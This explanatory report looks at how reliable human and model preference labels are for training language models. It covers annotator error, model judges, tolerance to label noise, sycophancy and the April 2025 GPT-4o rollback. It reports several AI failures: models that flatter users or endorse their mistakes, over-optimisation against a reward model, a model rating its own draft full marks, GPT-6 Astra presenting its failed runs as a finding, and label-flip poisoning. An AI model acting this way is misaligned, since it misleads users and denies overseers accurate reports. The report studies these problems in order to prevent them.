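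Errors are easier to define for some comparisons than for others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divided comparisons that people had already verified into objective and subjective ones, and had people and models relabel them together. The new labels matched the verified ones on 87% of objective comparisons and 77% of subjective ones. With similar examples also supplied, the figures rose to 93% and 84%.

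An error rate hardly makes sense for some datasets. The 3,603 annotators described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to give their own opinions rather than follow a rubric. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses the probability that people prefer one answer, so annotators can honestly choose different answers. If 70% of people prefer answer A, an auditor from the same population would disagree with the original annotator 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even if both reported their views accurately.

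### Labels from ordinary users

Chatbot users also produce preference labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to choose. Users know what they meant by their own questions, but a developer can't easily check their choices. The developer doesn't control what users ask, so it can't insert gold items or make users judge the same item twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from models of unequal quality. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answers more often than an inattentive one. Their formula is:

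P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. For one pair of models in the experiments, μ was 0.74, so a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's η from their history, and the developer keeps only the labels of users who seem attentive enough.

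The estimate is rough for anyone with a short history. Over 50 comparisons, a half-attentive user could easily choose the stronger model between 48% and 76% of the time, a range that includes the rates expected from both random clicking and full attention. A larger gap between the models makes attention easier to measure, but Cai and Li warn that weaker answers are less useful for training if they are too poor.

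The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users, who each made 50 comparisons. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. Removing the 20% of users who seemed least attentive improved the models trained on the remaining labels. This shows the method can work if people behave as the formula assumes, but real users may not.

The main analysis also assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. A user who carefully chooses short answers might often prefer the weaker model, and the algorithm would treat that person as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account, which would help if people with similar tastes ended up in the same group.

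A user can also read both replies closely and still not know which is right. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together probably doesn't know the answer, and may choose the confident, wrong reply. A developer could use that choice as evidence of which reply the user found more convincing, but would still need a pharmacist to label which one was right.

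## What assurance remains when models do part of the labelling?

Developers now get many of their labels from language models, which are faster and cheaper than human annotators. Other labels come from people who saw a model's output before giving their own judgment. A reviewer who receives a batch of 10,000 comparisons therefore needs to know how each label was produced, and whether anyone judged the same items without seeing a model's output.

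### How much labelling people still do

Developers publish little about this. The main public source is the *system card*, in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card, *claude fable 5*, lists its training material as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's April 2026 card has a section on crowd workers. According to *Anthropic*, an outside summary of the April card, these workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) found no meaningful differences between the newest card's training section and earlier ones.

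At least one leading developer therefore seems to still be paying people for preference labels. Anthropic does not appear to have published the number or share of its labels that it buys from people, so an outsider can't tell whether people supply half of them or one in a hundred.

Three other sources of training signal replace some of annotators' work. With *AI feedback*, a model chooses the answer that better follows the developer's written principles. With a *rubric*, the developer lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a model marks each one as met or not. With an *automatically checkable reward*, a program tests the answer, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known solution.

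People still write the principles, many of the criteria and many of the tests. There is less of this work to check than with individual labels, but each mistake affects more data. A wrong criterion in a rubric for 600 medical prompts can distort the scores for all of them, while an annotator's mistake on one question affects only one label.

Rubrics also need to rank their criteria by importance. The research organisation Epoch AI used rubrics to test whether models could do its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An average over many criteria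 can hide a fault like that. Suppose the confident but wrong answer about combining two medicines meets nine of ten criteria and fails only the one on dangerous combinations. It would score 90% and beat a correct answer that fails two criteria on style, unless the rubric makes the medical error decisive.

### Four arrangements and their records

Marking each label as "human" or "model" leaves out the cases where both contributed. The table covers four common arrangements. In the first three, the record also needs the model's exact version, its instructions and the annotator's code.

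| Arrangement | What else the record must contain | Human check that is still independent |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts and a person edits | The draft and the final version | A second person who judges the item without seeing the draft |
| A model criticises and a person judges | The criticism, and the person's choice before and after reading it | The first choice |
| A model labels and people check a sample | Every model label, the order of the answers, and how the developer chose the sample | The sample, if the checkers could not see the model's labels |
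| An annotator uses a chatbot unasked | Activity logs, since nobody recorded the chatbot's part | A second judgement under supervision |

For demonstrations, keeping the model's draft lets a reviewer see how much the annotator contributed. If a pharmacist changed two words in a 300-word answer, the text is mostly the model's, and the record should not present it as the pharmacist's work.

The second arrangement can easily preserve an independent judgement, because the platform can hide the criticism until the annotator has chosen. An annotator might first prefer the confident answer about the medicines, then read that it overlooks an interaction, look this up and switch. If the platform stores both choices, a reviewer can count how often annotators switched and check whether they were right to. A reviewer who sees only the final choice can't tell a good correction from a thoughtless concession.

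In the third arrangement, most labels involve no human judgement. The sample must meet the usual conditions for accepting a batch. Sampling sensitive topics separately matters even more here than with many annotators, because a model that has never learned about a particular interaction may get every item about it wrong.

### How suggestions change human labels

People who review a model's suggestions tend to accept them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people judged each excerpt. One group worked without suggestions, while three others saw themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list attributed to AI, or as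 options already highlighted.

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested themes that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested themes that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when the researchers treated the majority's labels as correct (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

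Majority votes by annotators who worked without suggestions left out 60% of the themes GPT-4 suggested, compared with 13 to 19% when annotators saw the suggestions. Showing the suggestions removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the disagreement with GPT-4, even when annotators were told that the list came from AI. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality may explain some of the increase.

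The higher score is misleading because GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, and only the human labels had moved closer to them. This shift could also change a study's conclusions. A majority of unaided annotators found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in only 4 of the excerpts, but a majority of those who saw GPT-4's plain list found it in 19.

Ordinary quality controls might have missed this. The researchers mixed in test questions on which earlier annotators had nearly all agreed, and annotators failed about 12% of them whether or not they had seen the model's suggestions. Agreement among annotators would also have risen. To detect excessive trust in the model, a developer could plant some wrong suggestions and count how many the annotators accept. For medical items, a pharmacist would first have to confirm that the suggestions were wrong.

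Schroeder and colleagues don't claim that the unaided labels were better. The suggestions may have taught inexperienced annotators how to do a difficult task, and annotators who saw them felt they understood it better. The experiment had crowdworkers label themes, not preferences, with suggestions from a 2023 version of GPT-4. A pharmacist may be more willing to overrule a model on a question about medicines. But the agreement that a model's suggestions produce doesn't show that they improved the labels.

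### Annotators who use chatbots unasked

Some annotators consult a model without telling anyone. An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. It based the estimate on keystroke records and a classifier for detecting machine-written text.

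The estimate is more than three years old and concerns a task that suits chatbots well. Veselovsky and colleagues were unsure whether it would apply to other tasks. No comparable recent figure seems to exist for preference labelling. But reports in 2026 that contractors lost their jobs for using AI to train OpenAI's models show that the practice continues.

Chatbot use by annotators is harder to detect in preference labels than in summaries, because a label may be a single click, with no text for a classifier to examine. An annotator can consult a chatbot on a phone and leave no trace on the platform. Asking for written reasons gives the developer more to examine, although a chatbot can write those too. A more promising check would use gold items that popular chatbots get wrong and qualified people get right. An annotator who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as one chatbot would deserve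 a closer look.

Undeclared model use also makes the developer's other checks less reliable. If an annotator copies a model's choices, testing that model against the "human" labels partly compares it with itself.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Many developers justify model labels by reporting how often they match the human majority. A figure of 68% is hard to interpret on its own, because individual annotators also disagree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each person instead:

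1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items.
2. The developer leaves out one person. For each item, the developer works out how often the model's label matches those of the remaining people, and how often the absent person's label does.
3. The developer calculates the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the absent person (ρ_model), and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
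4. A statistical test establishes whether ρ_model is greater than ρ_person − ε. Here ε is an allowance for the cost and effort of human work.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person, and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose two annotators and a pharmacist judge the medicines item. The annotators and the model prefer the confident wrong answer, and the pharmacist prefers the correct one. When the developer leaves out either annotator, the model ties with that annotator. When the developer leaves out the pharmacist, the model matches both annotators and the pharmacist matches neither, so the model wins by repeating the annotators' mistake.

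Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, for categorical labels, a model that always reproduces the majority's choice achieves the highest possible ρ_model against every person. The test therefore suits questions on which the majority is a good guide. For medical facts, a developer should compare the model with a reference work.

The allowance ε also needs care in a safety case. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 when the annotators were crowdworkers, 0.15 when they were trained annotators and 0.2 when they were experts. With ε at 0.2 and a large enough sample, a model could succeed against a pharmacist even if it matched the other annotators at least as well as the pharmacist did on 70% of items, while the pharmacist did at least as well as the model on 85%. A researcher on a limited budget may reasonably accept that gap, but in a safety case it allows the greatest loss where the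 developer had most reason to hire experts. Calderon and colleagues do suggest that people in high-stakes fields could require a model to succeed against more than half of the annotators.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference labelling, in which experts compared two chatbot conversations. It had only 120 items, and the models date from 2024, but success on other tasks doesn't automatically carry over. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

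### What newer models have and have not changed

Crowdsourced data often lack a fixed group of people who all label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such data. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and calculates how much Krippendorff's alpha changes, repeating this over many random draws. A model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha).

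The researchers tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. A photograph dataset with known answers offers some evidence that the method works. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

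Results on preference data are harder to interpret. On MultiPref, agreement among human annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.28. Replacing one label in three with a label from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. On all four datasets of preferences about generated images, video and speech, human agreement was below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. A pass on such data means that the model's labels are no worse than those of people who barely agreed with each other.

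The simulations also included a divided group. A model that followed the majority usually passed, and one that followed the minority rarely did when the majority dominated. If 70 people prefer a warm tone and 30 a plain one, a model that always chooses the warm answer could pass, and the record would omit the preference of the other 30. The researchers suggest testing the model separately within each subgroup, which requires the developer to know who belongs to which.

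Human annotators can be hard to replace with models even when they agree strongly with each other. On the Loneliness dataset, agreement (alpha) was 0.90 among people and no higher than 0.61 with any model's label included.

### Errors that a judge and a model share

A developer might use a second model to check the first and send only their disagreements to people. How well this works depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons.

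| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on which both are wrong | 100 | 800 |
| Comparisons on which they disagree | 1,800 | 400 |
| Agreement | 82% | 96% |
| First model's errors that people find by reviewing disagreements | 900 | 200 |

Both models are 90% accurate in each column, but the column with higher agreement has more shared errors. A developer who saw 96% agreement would probably be reassured, and would leave 800 shared errors in the data.

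Shared errors are especially likely when the judge resembles the model in training, because both may have learned from much the same text. If both have wrongly learned that two medicines are safe together, the model in training will confidently repeat the error and the judge will miss it. A judge may also favour text that resembles its own, even when it has the relevant facts.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Using a more capable judge may therefore not remove this bias. A developer who used such a judge to filter demonstrations could discard the best human examples and keep weaker ones written by a model.

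The size of the effect varies. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judging stories also differs from judging professional work, where a judge can miss a factual or technical fault.

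*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an unsigned note, reports that on complex professional work an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, matched the experts less well when it assessed capable OpenAI models. If that is right, an overall agreement rate close to the human one can hide weaker agreement on the answers a developer most wants to judge.

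In the extreme case, a model in training judges its own answers. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small model set its own rewards from 0 to 9. Before training, 71 of its 248 replies about its own answers contained a single number, and in 42 of those the number was 9. In one outcome, the trained model wrote that its draft was complete and deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a serious developer is unlikely to train a model this way, but a separate judge from the same family still partly resembles the model it grades.

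A judge from another developer helps if it makes different mistakes. The only way to find out is to have qualified people judge a random sample that includes items on which the models agree. Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal the 800 shared errors.

### A scoring fault in UltraFeedback

Model labels do have an advantage when something goes wrong, because the developer can store far more about each one. For example, in UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, a model scored chatbot answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. It also wrote a critique of each answer and gave an overall score.

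While preparing a model called Notus, a team read some of the highest-scoring answers in the data and found that many were poor and had highly negative written critiques. According to the model's notes, as told by the Hugging Face user dvilasuero, the team identified hundreds of examples with the same fault, reported it to the dataset's maintainers, and later narrowed the search to about 2,000 problematic examples. For Notus, they replaced the overall scores with the ratings for separate qualities.

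The team could trace the fault because the dataset included the critique as well as the number. If it had contained only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, a reader could have seen that some choices looked odd but not that they had a common cause. The separate ratings then made it possible to repair the dataset without new labels. By contrast, a person who clicks on the wrong answer usually leaves no explanation to compare with the click.

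However, the records revealed the fault only once somebody read the answers, and by then others had already built a training set from the faulty scores. A simple check for high scores paired with negative critiques could have caught the problem earlier, and a developer with good data lineage could then have listed every model trained on the affected rows.

UltraFeedback has a second problem, which cannot be repaired in the same way. *Helpful or Safe?* examines the version that reduces the four ratings to one verdict per prompt. When the more helpful answer is the less safe one, that verdict has to favour either helpfulness or safety. The developer should record this choice openly as a requirement, because it comes from a formula and can look like a neutral calculation.

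### A model judge as a software tool

Functional safety engineers already have rules for software that helps make a product but isn't part of it. IEC 61508 sorts these tools into three classes by the harm that a fault in the tool could do. A text editor is in the lowest class, a test program is in the middle class because it could fail to reveal an error in the product, and a compiler is in the highest because it could introduce one. ISO 26262 also considers how likely the developer is to notice the tool's mistake. *Qualification* means gathering enough evidence to justify relying on the tool for a stated purpose.

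A model that checks human labels for mistakes is like the test program, and one that supplies the labels is like the compiler. A developer who trains directly on a judge's labels would therefore need stronger evidence than one who uses the judge to decide which labels people should reread.

The first requirement is a *fixed version* of the model judge, including its weights, instructions, principles and settings, and the program that turns its text into a score, since a fault in any of these can change the labels. If the developer rents the judge over the internet, the supplier may update or withdraw it, and a reviewer may be unable to reproduce the labels. Under IEC 61508, engineers must qualify each new version of a tool. For a model judge, even a reworded instruction could justify a new test.

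The developer would also need a list of the judge's known failure modes, with measurements. Some are easy to test. Swapping the order of the two answers shows whether the judge favours the first position, and adding sentences with no content shows whether it rewards length. To test for self-preference, the developer needs pairs in which qualified people preferred another model's or a person's answer to the judge's own.

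*Tests on the intended use* are harder for a judge of tone than for a compiler, because the judge has no specification to be tested against. A developer could reasonably qualify a judge to recognise dangerous combinations of medicines listed in a named reference work. If the judge made no errors on about 300 relevant items, the earlier sampling rule would support a claim that its error rate on such items is below 1%. For tone or caution, the nearest substitute is the alternative annotator test, but it can show only that the judge's labels are consistent with those of a particular group of people.

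Within those limits, there is a good case for preferring a model judge. In the small test described earlier, people who judged the same pairs again three days later made the same choice only 68% of the time. A developer can make a fixed judge far more repeatable, although small differences in computation may still change a few close decisions. An outsider with access can regenerate all 10,000 labels, which no assessor could ask the original annotators to do.

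Repeatability also helps when the guideline changes. After adding a rule that medical errors outweigh style, the developer could run the judge under both versions and list every label that differs. With human labels, somebody would have to read all 600 medical comparisons to find the 25 that needed changing. People would still have to check whether the judge had applied the new rule correctly, but they could start with the labels that differ.

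However, a model judge that misses an interaction will probably miss it on every run, so ten identical labels from one judge provide much less assurance than ten separate human judgements. Scattered human mistakes may partly cancel out when several people label an item, but repeated runs do not cancel out a model's systematic mistakes.

Programmers do not normally write code to exploit a compiler's faults, but reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. The judge's error rate on ordinary answers may therefore understate its error rate on answers the model writes late in training. To measure that later rate, the developer would have to collect new test items from those later answers and have people assess them without seeing the judge's scores.

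## Do well-made labels lead to safer models?

Suppose a batch of 10,000 comparisons passes every check described so far. The guideline is clear, qualified annotators followed it, and a reviewer found few errors in the sample. The developer still can't conclude that the model will be safe. Hawkins and colleagues concede in AMLAS that data alone cannot guarantee a model's safety. Label checks also don't test the three steps between the labels and a user's conversation.

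| Step | What the developer assumes | How it could fail for the question about combining two medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Labels to reward model | The reward model picks up the reason for the annotators' choices | It learns that cautious wording wins, but not which combinations are dangerous |
| Reward model to trained model | The scores stay accurate on the new answers that the model writes during training | The model arrives at a reassuring wrong answer that scores higher than any answer the annotators saw |
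| Trained model to behaviour in use | The tests resemble real conversations | The model answers correctly in a test but gives way when a user insists that the medicines are safe |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the first two steps, but the developer still has to assume that what the model learned from the labelled pairs carries over to new answers.

### How much random error training can absorb

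Researchers can study the first two steps by adding errors on purpose. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth and used them to label pairs of answers. They made a chosen share of the labels wrong and trained a small language model on them with DPO. They then measured the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's.

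When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% wrong labels, but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Gao and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40% of the labels in real preference data are wrong, so some datasets probably exceed the 30% error rate below which additional errors had a smaller effect. But the experiment used simulated errors, a model with only 770 million parameters, and a reward model to judge which answers were better.

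Later work on programming found a similar tolerance. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, rewarded a model for writing programs that passed automatic tests, but reversed some of the test results. With up to 20% reversed, the average final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without errors, although given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be nearly three points. At 30% the score was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially.

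The mathematics is easiest to follow when an error reverses all the results for a prompt at once. If this happens with probability p, then on average:

learning signal with errors = (1 − 2p) × learning signal without errors

When p is 0.2, 60% of the signal remains and still points in the right direction. At 0.5 no signal remains, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite of what the developer wants.

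Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so a result that was wrong on one pass could be right on the next, whereas a wrong stored label stays wrong on every pass. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports much greater damage from incorrect annotations. Accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than with clean data, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for using the right format. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that noisy rewards do less damage when the model is already well suited to the task, which is one possible reason for the conflicting results. Both papers concern reasoning tasks with rewards that can be checked, so neither shows how many errors a developer could tolerate in preference labels.

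A developer who reports only a reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons, the usual test, could miss a considerable loss of signal from wrong preference labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's 2022 data. Reversing 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% reversed labels for the smaller of two reward models and at about 33% for the larger.

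### Errors that point the same way

Random labeling errors partly cancel out because they push the scores in different directions. Errors that come from a taste the annotators share push the scores in the same direction, so the reward model learns that taste.

In the earlier medical example, annotators preferred the faulty answer in 25 of 90 comparisons. If those mistakes are scattered, the accurate answer wins 65 times out of 90, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score about one point higher (ln(65/25) ≈ 0.96). If instead the faulty answer is the more confident one in 30 of the comparisons, and all 25 mistakes are among those 30, the faulty answer wins five times out of six on those pairs and scores 1.6 points higher. The label error rate is 0.25% of the batch in both cases. But in the second case, a reward model could learn to favor confidence over accuracy, and ten times as many labels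 from the same annotators would only strengthen that preference.

Gao and colleagues found that purely random noise, noise that was more common on close comparisons, and noise from inaccurate scores did similar harm. None of these favoured a particular kind of answer, so the finding does not extend to shared biases. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested one such bias by reversing labels according to answer length, so that they favoured short answers. When 20% or more of the labels were reversed, a training method designed to cope with noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

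It also matters which comparisons are mislabeled. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the two answers were closest, the signal almost disappeared. The smaller reward model then disagreed with one trained on the original labels on about 40% of test comparisons, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest difference. Reversing every close label is a worst case, because undecided annotators would choose wrongly on only about half of them. Annotators who all settled close calls by tone would come nearer to that worst case.

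*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) explains that deliberately false labels can also alter a model. Label quality therefore includes controlling who can change the labels and recording where each one came from.

### Do preference labels reward agreement?

The most studied shared preference is for answers that agree with the user. A model that flatters users or endorses their mistakes is called *sycophantic*.

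Early evidence came from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of the company's 2022 data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers used these differences to predict the annotators' choices. The predictions were right for 71.3% of the comparisons set aside for testing. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But annotators also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

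The researchers then wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected and explained it. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest ones, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

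Newer work suggests that the effect is smaller and depends on how developers collect the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares Anthropic's data with votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from different models, and with Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. A model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was right. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

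| Comparisons | Anthropic (2022) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| The user makes a correct factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| The user makes a wrong claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

A good answer should agree with a correct claim, so much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless. The Chatbot Arena figures are more worrying because the preference is stronger when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter and when the stakes are high. A developer who looked only at the first row would rank Anthropic's data as the most biased and miss this pattern.

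Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of annotators explain part of the difference. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that people who do this reward agreement more than independent annotators do, because they may believe the mistake in their question. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture but do not test it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

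A developer can act on these results before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend breaking the data down by topic and by whether the user's claim is valid, then rebalancing the data so that labels don't reward agreement where the user needs correcting.

### What happens when a model trains for the score

A slight bias in the reward model can become a strong one in the trained model. Shapira and colleagues derive how this happens in an idealised version of RLHF. If every answer that endorses a user's mistake scores the same amount more than every answer that corrects it, then:

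odds of endorsing after training = odds before × exp(β × score gap)

Here β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model endorses the mistake 20% of the time before training and the gap is one point. With the same labels and reward model, the share rises to 40% when β is 1, 65% when β is 2, and 83% when β is 3. If the model never endorsed the mistake before training, the share would stay at zero.

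To see how common such gaps are, the researchers used a set of questions in which the user suggested something false. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the false suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several answers per question and selected the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made endorsement more common on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher, and rarer on the rest. The same training can therefore make a model more truthful about most questions but less truthful about a sizeable minority.

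The wider problem is *over-optimisation*, in which a developer keeps raising the score after it has stopped tracking what people want. Early in training, higher-scoring answers are usually better, because the reward model can detect ordinary mistakes. Once the model being trained stops making those mistakes, it can gain more from qualities that the reward model overvalues, such as length or a confident tone, so the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

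Wu compared several reward models, including one trained on labels of which half had been reversed. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the best answer from groups of increasing size. Every reward model gave its picks higher scores as the groups grew, even the one trained on the reversed labels. But according to a reward model trained on the original labels, that model's picks were no better than random ones. A rising reward score is therefore poor evidence that training is going well, and a developer needs a second measure that isn't used in training.

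It is less clear how much preference training adds to sycophancy in practice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Scores after supervised training on example answers were already at least 92% as high as those after preference training. Sharma and colleagues had also observed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began.

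These results suggest that preference labels are not the main cause of sycophancy, at least in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Other annotation could still contribute, because supervised training examples include demonstrations. A developer who audits the comparisons but not the demonstrations could therefore miss the cause.

### Wrong answers that convince people

If annotators approve answers that look right, training might teach a model to give convincing answers even when they are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems. People judged answers to 250 questions per task, from models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each question about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

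After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming. People also accepted wrong answers more often. In the version of the reading task that used a general reward model, the rate rose from 47% to 70%. It rose from 41% to 65% in the other version and by 18 points in programming.

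A later examination of the code weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage, so both models had little to use besides how persuasive an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

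The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and left out the part with human judges, so the original finding might still hold elsewhere. Wen and colleagues also told the replicators that they had limited the information deliberately. Even so, the original result no longer supports a general claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading. The more useful lesson is that a reward model may learn the wrong thing from a correct label if it lacks the information behind that label. For example, a pharmacist might consult a reference work to choose the right answer about whether two medicines interact. If the developer gives the reward model only the two answers, it may learn the pharmacist's apparent preference for caution and nothing about the interaction. The developer could store the reference entry with the label and supply it during training.

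Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the underlying risk. They note that it has already occurred in a commercial product, through feedback from users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It withdrew the update within days because the model was too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is more detailed.

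The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

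Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable figures, and it chose to release the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

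The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A safety engineer would treat the new signal as a change of data source and ask for an *impact analysis* before release, to work out what the change could affect and which checks the team must repeat or add. The analysis would have started with what a thumbs-up measures. Users who click the button follow no labelling guideline and are reporting that they liked an answer. An audit could have found every click genuine and correctly stored, because the fault was in using the clicks as evidence of a good answer without asking what else they rewarded.

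The analysis should also have covered the tests. The small user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates, choices between answers and usage, so people who liked being agreed with would raise its scores, just as they would raise the new training signal. The Model Spec contained a requirement about sycophancy, but no release test was linked to it, a gap that traceability is supposed to expose.

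Neither account separates the feedback signal's effect from the effects of the other changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much harm thumbs-up data does, though it is better evidence that a developer can test each change separately and still be surprised by the combination. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

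### What labelling records add to a test

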